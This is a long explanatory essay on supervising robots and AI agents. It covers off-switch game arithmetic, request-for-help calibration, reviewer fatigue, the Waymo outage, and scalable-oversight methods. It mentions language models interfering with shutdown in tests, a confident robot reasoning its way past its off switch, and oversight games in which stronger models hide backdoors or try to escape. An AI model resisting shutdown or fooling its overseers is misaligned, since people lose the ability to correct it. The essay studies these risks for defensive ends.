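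Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct and decides accordingly.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

Deferring is best for the robot because the person allows a good action and stops a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

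The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot has to aim at the person's good rather than at a fixed goal of its own, and it has to be uncertain about what that good is. The person has to know the value of the action and choose well. The result also assumes that the game happens only once, that the robot has no other way to learn what the person wants, and that it loses nothing by asking. The last assumption fails whenever the robot has no time to wait for an answer.

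If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whichever choice is right, the value of deferring becomes 0.6 − 1.4e. This is positive until e reaches about 43%. Above that error rate, the robot does better to switch itself off.

A robot has less reason to defer when it is more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.9, acting without asking is worth 0.7, and deferring is worth 0.9 − 1.1e. It should then bypass anyone who is wrong more than about 18% of the time. That may be right if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a wrongly confident robot would reason the same way. The tidying robot might be 90% sure that a walking frame is clutter because walking frames nearly always were in private homes. Making the robot very uncertain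 about everything isn't a solution, because it would then be of little use.

The robot may also have information that the person lacks. In that case, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. Letting the two exchange limited information can even make the robot defer less often. In the care home, the night nurse may see only the word "tidying" on a screen, so if she stops the robot, it learns little about whether moving the frame is a good idea.

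The game describes an ideal planner, and no VLA model trained by imitation calculates anything like these values. Resistance to shutdown is a more relevant concern for the general-purpose models that now plan some robots' work, since in tests some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is another reason for a stop button to bypass the model and act on the power supply or a separate safety controller. Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a hand-held stop control for Digit 5, which is due to ship in 2027 (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). A nurse carrying one could stop a robot from across the corridor if she noticed the problem in time.

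## Human supervision during operation

People can supervise a working system in three main ways: approving each step before it happens, watching and intervening, or responding to the system's requests for help. To intervene, a nurse with a stop button must first notice that the robot is doing something wrong.

Approval gives the nurse the most power in principle, since the robot does nothing without her consent, but she has to decide on every step. Suppose, for illustration, that the tidying robot makes 200 choices a night about what to pick up and where to put it, and she needs 20 seconds to check each one. She would spend 67 minutes a night approving how the robot handles items such as socks and cups. Intervention requires no decisions from her while the robot works well, but she has to be watching when it makes a mistake and recognise the mistake before the walking frame is in the cupboard.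 Requests for help take the least of her time, but they depend on the robot detecting its own uncertainty. It will not ask for help if it classifies a walking frame as clutter with high confidence.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

Much of the research on asking for help builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model plans the next step in words, and a separate component turns the words into movement. The planner writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The planner then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability of each letter. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids favouring short options, since language models tend to give sentences lower probabilities just for being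 longer.

Suppose the tidying robot finds a walking frame beside a bed, and the planner gives these illustrative probabilities:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Put the frame in the cupboard | 0.55 |
| B. Leave the frame where it is | 0.30 |
| C. Stand the frame against the far wall | 0.09 |
| D. Take the frame to the laundry | 0.02 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.04 |

The robot keeps every option to which its planner gives a probability at or above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. If more than one remains, it shows them to a person, who picks one. To set the threshold, developers collect scenarios with known right answers and record the probability that the planner gave each right answer. They then use conformal prediction to calculate a threshold that the right answer will reach in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%, if those scenarios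 resemble the ones collected.

With a threshold of 0.25, options A and B remain, so the robot asks the nurse. If the developer had calibrated in private homes, where the planner was usually confident and right, the threshold might instead be 0.5. Only option A would then remain, and the robot would put the frame in the cupboard without asking. The care home would therefore need its own calibration scenarios. This is feasible, since Ren and colleagues needed only about four hours to label 400 examples of multi-step tasks.

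Tasks with several steps need stricter calibration. If the planner's options include the right one 85% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, they will include it at every step of a five-step task only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by the step at which the planner assigned the right option its lowest probability. A threshold based on these scores applies the target rate to the whole plan.

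KnowNo was tested in simulation and on real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were given to the planner. A mobile robot in an office kitchen handled ambiguous requests, such as to put "the bowl" in a microwave when one of two bowls was metal.

| | Sorting food | Office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
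| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Trials with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
| Completed tasks if the robot never asked | 38% | 51% |

KnowNo met its targets, but the robots asked for help in most trials. A simpler method with similar success rates needed help more often, in every sorting trial and 81% of kitchen trials. In the kitchen, the robot did not complete every task it had planned correctly. KnowNo's guarantee does not cover these failures, because it assumes that the planner has an accurate description of the objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

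A robot with a weaker planner can still meet the target by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the planner with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, 87% of the kitchen plans were still correct, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases. Recalibrating a robot for a care home could also make it ask more often, so keeping it reliable might take a great deal of the staff's time.

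The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the kitchen robot asks for help in 67% of trials and the person answers wrongly one time in ten, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points, from 87% to about 80%. The drop could be larger if the person makes more mistakes, as a tired nurse might.

### Newer methods for vision-language-action models

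KnowNo chooses between steps described in words, whereas a VLA model produces movements many times a second. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty in the small numbered steps from which some VLA models build a movement. A second network tracks this uncertainty over time to determine when the robot should ask for help. The method worked best when people had labelled the moments when help was needed, though coarser labels were a practical alternative. *INSIGHT* used conformal prediction only as a baseline, and concluded that policies acting over time need methods designed for them.

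*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold differently, using complete tasks. The researchers call in an expert whenever the robot's uncertainty crosses a candidate threshold, and check how often the tasks succeed. This accounts for small uncertain movements that cause trouble only later. The paper also describes other successors to KnowNo that improve the planner's reasoning before calibration, fine-tune it so that fewer options remain, or extend the method to several robots.

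Asking a person helps only if the robot can act on the answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates uncertainty about what a person wants from uncertainty about what the robot can do. If someone asks the robot to put a block "into the hole" and there are two holes, asking which one resolves the uncertainty. But if the person wants the left hole and every movement the policy proposes leads to the right one, the robot needs more training. The method uses a learned world model to predict where each proposed movement would lead, then compares these predictions with the person's possible intentions. The researchers also warn that a poorly calibrated model leaves too many options open, so the robot asks too often.

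### Corrections as training data

When a person takes over from a robot, the recording can become training data. Suppose the gripper slips off a laundry bag and gets caught on the trolley, and a trained staff member steers the arm back and lifts the bag by its handles. The recording pairs an image of the robot's mistake with the movement that corrected it. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include this situation because skilled demonstrators seldom get into it.

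Recordings of a person taking over when the robot goes wrong help keep errors from compounding, because they teach the policy to recover from its own mistakes. A few dozen recoveries may therefore help more than the same number of flawless runs. Developers usually repeat the process, since the retrained policy will make different mistakes. They also have to edit the recordings, because training by imitation would otherwise teach the policy to repeat the mistakes it made in the seconds before the takeover.

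Li and colleagues list this kind of refinement among the ways to make VLA models safer during training. Spoken guidance can serve the same purpose, as it did when π0.7 learned the air fryer task from a coach's instructions. If the care home collected five corrections a night, it would have 150 in a month, as many as the integrator's original demonstrations, and they would come from occupied rooms instead of an empty wing (these details are all illustrative).

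Corrections cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed and fixed through the robot. If the robot puts a walking frame in the cupboard and a nurse carries it back herself, the log still shows a successful tidying job. Staff need an easy way to mark such a job as wrong afterwards. Staff may also disagree about what the robot should do. One nurse might steer it away from a pile of books that another would have let it clear. The integrator has to decide whose correction counts, and has to retest the robot after each round of fine-tuning because the new training can damage other skills.

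### Attention, trust and time to take over

Intervention depends on people staying alert while almost nothing happens, which is hard. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, describes experiments that Norman Mackworth ran between 1948 and 1950. People who watched a display for rare signals became much worse at detecting them within the first half hour.

Automated aids can make people more likely to miss problems. The same essay cites a 1999 flight simulation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which some participants had an aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid gave no warning, they missed 41% of the problems, while participants without the aid missed only 3%.

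If those rates held in the care home, adding a monitor that caught 90% of failures would slightly reduce the share caught, from the 97% the nurse would catch alone to about 96%, because she would catch only 59% of the failures the monitor missed. This exaggerates the problem, since no nurse could watch a robot that closely all night. But it shows why an integrator can't simply add a monitor's detection rate to a person's.

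Reliable automation also leaves people out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how designers automate routine work and leave people to handle rare emergencies, but people who no longer do the routine work lose the skill and situational awareness that an emergency requires. The blog essay gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, its autopilot disconnected, the pilots responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died.

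Even an alert person needs time to take over, and for a remote operator part of the delay comes from the network. According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, the robotaxi company Waymo reported a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres while the video reaches the operator and the reply returns to the car. The operator also needs time to notice the problem, understand it and choose a response.

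The supervisor's response usually takes longer than the network delay. If the night nurse needs five seconds to look up, work out what the robot is doing and press stop, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s will have travelled 2.5 metres (these figures are also illustrative). A person can stop a slow mistake, such as a robot carrying a frame down a corridor, but preventing collisions requires an automatic safeguard. Waymo's remote staff, for example, only advise the car, which does not depend on them to brake.

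### How people supervise software agents

Software agents provide much better data on supervision than robots do, because their developers can record every approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.

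Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for problems. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people should have stepped in. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not ask at the right moments.

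The evidence on step-by-step approval is much less favourable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or make a change. This doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

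The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 110 through. Adding these testers to the automated check would have added less than one percentage point to the share stopped.

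Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

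Many users had already found ways around the approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People will probably disable a safeguard that interrupts them this often, and a care home should expect the same if nurses must approve every minor action a robot takes.

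Reviewing finished work has a similar weakness. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on individual lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

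The agents may have improved during that time, which would justify some extra trust. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and do not claim to have established the cause. They found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. This fits habituation better than well-founded trust, but reviewers would also comment less if they found fewer faults.

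### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Approval counts show whether people look closely, but not what they would need to see. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines that question through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team there tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research work by giving them repeatable tasks and examining the results, logs and failures.

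In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent produced a neat file, and its numbers fell within the permitted range. When the researchers checked its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have accepted the work.

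Another task required an agent to label when a fly's legs were on the ground or in the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the lead researcher checked a simple graph to see whether the lines for the two sides rose and fell in turn. This let him rule out some serious errors in seconds without reading the agent's log. But the graph could still look right if every label was off by one video frame, which can happen when data passes from a program that counts from 0 to one that counts from 1, or the reverse.

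Both examples show that a supervisor needs to know how the work should be done. Passi and Singh draw on their fieldwork and earlier research to identify four components of effective oversight. They use "oversight" broadly, to include the power to stop a system. The care-home examples are illustrative.

| Component | What the supervisor needs | The night nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand what the system can do and how it fails | Knows that the robot treats objects on the floor as clutter |
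| Observation | To see and interpret what it is doing | Sees "moving walking frame, room 14" instead of "tidying" |
| Control | To set limits on what it may do | Can close a bedroom to the robot for the night |
| Intervention | To stop or correct it in time | Can halt it before it leaves the room |

Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Adding a pause button is easier than showing people when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that the builders of the agents they observed tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation.

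Providing more information is not enough either. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read them all. Passi and Singh recommend choosing a few signals that reveal a serious failure while someone can still act, much as the graph of the fly's legs did. For the tidying robot, a list of the personal belongings it has moved in the past hour would probably be more useful than a live video feed.

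The fieldwork describes a team that evaluates agents for a living and usually examines the agents' work afterwards, so it does not show how a busy person would supervise one in real time. But it suggests a risk, because even experts can initially accept a wrong method when the result looks right, and a nurse with 60 residents has far less time to check.

### One operator, many machines

A company can reduce the cost of supervision by having one person help many robots remotely. The average number of operators busy at any moment is

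operators busy = robots × minutes of help per robot per hour ÷ 60

If 100 robots each need two minutes of help an hour, they keep an average of 3.3 operators busy. Even with four operators, some robots may have to wait, because requests don't arrive evenly. Erlang C, a standard formula for staffing call centres, estimates the waiting time if requests arrive at random and independently. The table assumes that each robot asks about once an hour and that the average request takes two minutes.

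| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds |

With two operators more than the bare minimum, robots rarely have to wait for help. But this calculation fails if something affects all the robots at once. If a faulty software update makes every robot request help ten times as often, the robots will need 33 operators, and one or two extra people on the shift will make little difference.

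With only five operators, nearly the whole fleet stops. Each robot now works for about four minutes before it needs two minutes of help. Five operators can answer 150 requests an hour, which keeps only about 10 robots working at a time. Another 5 are getting help, and the other 85 wait an average of 34 minutes.

Robots in different care homes could easily run into the same problem at the same time. During a winter flu outbreak, staff wear masks, bedroom doors stay shut and equipment stands in the corridors. All the robots might then ask more questions in the same week, when the nurses have the least time to answer them.

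### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog slowed responses, which added to the congestion.

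The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by the December power outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 of the company's cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average.

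According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The same event had overloaded both the channel for the cars' requests for help and the hotline the city used.

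This follows the pattern in the staffing calculation, in which a shared disturbance causes many more requests, a queue forms, and machines stand still while they wait. The size of the increase is harder to check because Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made or how long they waited. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. If all the cars were in use, an average of 1.4 minutes of help per car per hour would keep every worker busy.

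Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, as Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford, points out. This made the problem worse, and the calculation leaves it out. To clear a jam, operators may have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each one separately. Adding operators would not necessarily solve this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right about the driving, but the rule that made the cars request confirmation was also a design choice. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. The rule suited a few cars in a city with working traffic lights, but it caused trouble when hundreds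 of cars met a widespread outage, because the fleet was then operating outside the conditions it was built for, even though the streets were the same.

Waymo's main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Cutting requests to operators by nine-tenths relieves them as much as having ten times as many of them. It also removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars can handle dark junctions well enough on their own. Waymo told the city that it had improved training for its hotline staff and now sorts problems by urgency. At the hearing in March, it declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

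A fleet operator can also reduce the demand for help by withdrawing machines early. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and suspended the service, but it let passengers finish their trips first. A robot company could decide beforehand that robots between jobs will park themselves if the average wait for help exceeds, for example, two minutes. The robots would need a safe place to park that they can reach without human help.

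Autonomous vehicle companies have no common standard for remote help. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven American companies about their remote operators, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the companies' network delays varied. This suggests that each company decides how much delay is safe. Waymo was the only one of the seven with operators overseas, and about half of its remote workers are in the Philippines.

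### Local knowledge, time, authority and practice

San Francisco officials asked how somebody in the Philippines could judge conditions on their streets. Distance hardly matters for many questions, such as whether a robot has gripped a laundry bag properly, because a remote operator can tell from a picture. But the operator can't tell from a picture that the resident in room 14 fell on Tuesday and now needs her walking frame within reach. The robot's software should therefore send questions about grip and navigation to the remote centre, and questions about residents and their belongings to the nurse. If the nurse doesn't answer, the robot should leave the belongings where they are.

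The nurse also needs time for this work. A robot that needs two minutes of help an hour takes 20 minutes of a ten-hour night, and five such robots take 100 minutes. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations treat supervision as part of the job, with its own time, training and staff, instead of adding it to a full workload. If the manager gives the nurse five robots without assigning her fewer residents, she will probably start approving the robots' requests without reading them.

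The nurse would use her time better if she made fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of them probably just wanted a different plan, so the figure does not measure how well they detect danger, but they clearly did not approve plans automatically. The tidying robot could show the nurse its plan at the start of the night, including the rooms it will enter and any walking frames it expects to move. She could cross the frames off the plan in a few seconds.

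The authority to stop a robot matters most when stopping it is inconvenient. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who may halt a system, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or challenge a result. In the care home, the nurse should be able to switch the robot off for the rest of the night without first proving that something is wrong. If she has to explain every stop to a manager the next morning, she may hesitate when a resident is at risk.

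People lose the ability to supervise if they never use it. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, lists preserving people's practical skills as one of five conditions for handing work to an agent. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Bainbridge's older observation about automation. A care home could have its staff do the tidying themselves one night a week so they still know which belongings each resident wants close by.

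Staff can practise intervening as well. The trainer could occasionally add a harmless but clearly wrong request to the robot's list, as Anthropic's researchers did with their testers, and tell the nurse afterwards whether she caught it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check the work of anyone who has approved a long run of changes without objection. During training, every nurse should also stop a moving robot a few times while it holds a spare walking frame, so that her first attempt doesn't come during an emergency.

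## Using AI to help people supervise AI

Training and extra time make supervisors better at their job, but they hardly increase how much a supervisor can check. A robot that performs 50 actions per second performs 180,000 an hour. A software agent works more slowly, but it may still run more commands in a day than anyone wants to read. Some work is also too specialised for its supervisor, such as the fruit-fly analysis in which an agent used one fly to represent all the others.

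*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, argues that agents already act faster and more often than the person legally responsible for them can follow. The mismatch is worst where a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the shortfall the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

AI can narrow this gap by doing some of the checking, but only if organisations use it. Some may go without oversight to save money or through negligence.

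"Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. These methods usually rely on help from AI. The main difficulty is knowing when to trust the helper, since it is an AI system too.

### Four ways to check difficult work

The oldest idea is to break a task into parts small enough to check. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a version of this called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions. For the fruit-fly task, a checker could ask whether the agent computed an average for each fly and whether it then averaged across the group, and would have found the shortcut by asking whether it included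 every fly.

Reviewing a robot's work in parts is less effective when the mistake is not in any one of them. A checker that reviews a care home one bedroom at a time might find every room in order and miss 12 laundry bags that the robot has left in front of the fire exit.

A second method is critique, which Saunders and colleagues studied in 2022. One model does the work, another lists possible flaws, and a person decides which flaws are real. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it unaided. The person still depends on the critic to find the serious flaws, and may waste time on mistaken objections.

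In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. For example, the question might be whether the tidying robot was right to put a walking frame in the cupboard. One model argues that the frame was blocking the way to the door. The other replies that the resident fell on Tuesday and that her care plan now requires the frame beside her bed. The judge only has to read one line of the care plan to check that requirement, rather than review the whole night's work. The method assumes that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

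The last method changes how developers train a model. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues tested in 2023, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker supervisor produced. Some of the labels are wrong, but the strong model may pick up what the supervisor was trying to express and do better than its teacher. A common measure of success is

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

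where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap.

A strong student can ignore random mistakes in its labels more easily than consistent ones. If staff label the robot's work from photographs and mark every clear floor "good", even when the robot cleared it by removing walking frames, the student will learn that removing them is good. Nobody can calculate the ceiling in real use, because that would require correct labels, and the method is needed only when those are missing.

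### How oversight fares as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Language models played four games in which one side tries to mislead or outwit an overseer. The paper rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in 11. For general ability, it used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The table gives the paper's estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

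| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with others to identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the estimates for the other three games, but it is close to useless because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

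The trends behind these numbers are more encouraging for debate. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. On the fourth, ability made little difference for either side. In the programming game, by contrast, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight task should favour the overseer from the start, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the system it oversees.

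They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the target is 400 points above the trusted model, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If an overseer beats an opponent of equal ability ten times in 11, checking the target directly succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them raises the success rate of each step to 76%, and of the whole chain to 58%. A third step lowers the chain's success rate slightly, to 56%. Chaining helps only when overseers already have an advantage over opponents of equal ability. If they beat their equals only half the time, direct checking succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step chain 6%.

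The direction of the results is more reliable than any single figure. The percentages in the table are predictions for the best chain, calculated from lines fitted to the results. In the programming games the researchers ran, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate depends heavily on extending those lines. The models are also old, and they misled their overseers because the researchers told them to. In debate, real systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, or one side might win because its position is easier to argue.

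### Judging work that has no answer key

In most of these games, a program or a known answer determines who won. Much of what people would like AI to check can't be checked this way, such as whether a care home's plan for its robot is sensible.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI judgement in AI safety research, a field with the same problem. A model wrote sets of research proposals. For each set, four experienced researchers read the proposals alone and scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about and scored at least two points apart. For each pair, a model has to choose the proposal that the researchers preferred.

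The task is hard for people. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only confident judgements were counted, and to 77% when only clear differences in score were counted.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Nearly every other model scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents' ability. The 60% is weak evidence of skill, because random guessing on 92 pairs would do at least as well about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested many models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

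A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither people nor Fable 5 a fair chance. The commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes per proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More time might well help, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

These are judgements about research, and a model may be much better at noticing that a mug is about to fall. But the result shows that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how good its judgement is. A care home that wants a model to review its robot's plans should first have staff judge a few dozen past cases, then measure how often the model agrees with them.

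### Choosing among a robot's possible movements

Debate is too slow to decide how a robot should reach for a cup, so researchers have adapted the idea behind it, that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Software can sample several actions from the probability distribution that a VLA model outputs, and a second model, called a verifier, picks one.

RoboMonkey, which Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) built around the VLA model OpenVLA, works as follows:

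1. The policy proposes a few actions for the current camera image.
2. A majority vote among them decides whether the gripper should be open or closed.
3. The software fits a bell curve to the proposed movements and draws 16 candidates from it, which is quicker than running the policy 16 times.
4. The verifier scores each candidate, and the robot carries out the best one.

To train the verifier, the researchers generated 20 million comparisons from recorded demonstrations. In each pair, the action closer to the human demonstrator's counted as better, so nobody had to label the pairs. On a real arm facing unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of trials and OpenVLA alone in 35%. Each system had 40 trials, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

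Choosing among candidates helps only if at least one is good. If each candidate is independently good with probability p, the chance that at least one of k candidates is good is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five candidates, that chance is 83%. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates whether there is a good candidate from whether the scorer recognises it, because a system can fail for either reason. Candidates drawn from one policy are rarely independent. If the tidying robot has classified a walking frame as clutter, all 16 candidates may move the frame to the cupboard by slightly different routes.

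Rewording the instruction produces more varied candidate actions. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model looks at the scene once, before the robot starts, and writes eight versions of the instruction. The policy then proposes five actions for each version. A verifier called CoVer scores all 40 actions against the user's original instruction, picks the version with the best average score, and then picks the highest-scoring action for that version.

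The researchers compared verification with using the same reworded instructions to train the policy itself. In simulation, with deliberately difficult instructions, verification did better by 15 percentage points on familiar tasks and 12 points on unfamiliar ones. The paper's abstract gives larger gains of 22 and 13 points, which appear to compare the two methods combined against policy training alone. The combination succeeded 65.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 62% on unfamiliar ones, up from 41.5% and 29.7% for the original policy.

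The verifier mattered more than the rewording. When the robot used one random rewording and no verifier, its success rate barely changed on familiar tasks and fell slightly on unfamiliar ones, and success rates on individual tasks ranged from 1% to 78%. CoVer also raised the success rate of a stronger policy, π0.5, on a harder set of simulated tasks, but only from 3.8% to 13.1%, so a verifier can make much better use of a policy's abilities and still leave the robot unreliable.

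### Whether the judge is fast enough

A robot that performs 50 actions per second starts a new one every 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for any verifier described here to approve each action separately. If the robot carries out actions in chunks of 50, the software has one second to choose the next chunk while the current one runs. The table compares several systems against that one-second limit.

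| System | Candidates | Time per decision | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with CoVer | 16 | 0.45 s | 23 |
| OpenVLA with RoboMonkey | 16 | 0.65 s | 33 |
| π0.5 alone | 1 | 0.68 s | 34 |
| π0.5 with a small verifier | 2 | 0.72 s | 36 |
| π0.5 with GPT-6 Astra as judge | 2 | 7.4 s | 370 |
| π0.5 with GPT-5 as judge | 2 | 27.7 s | 1,384 |

The last four rows are for π0.5 and come from *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The RoboMonkey row comes from RoboMonkey's own tests. Small differences between rows mean little because the measurements used different hardware, and the times for π0.5 alone, the small verifier and the GPT models include the simulator's running time.

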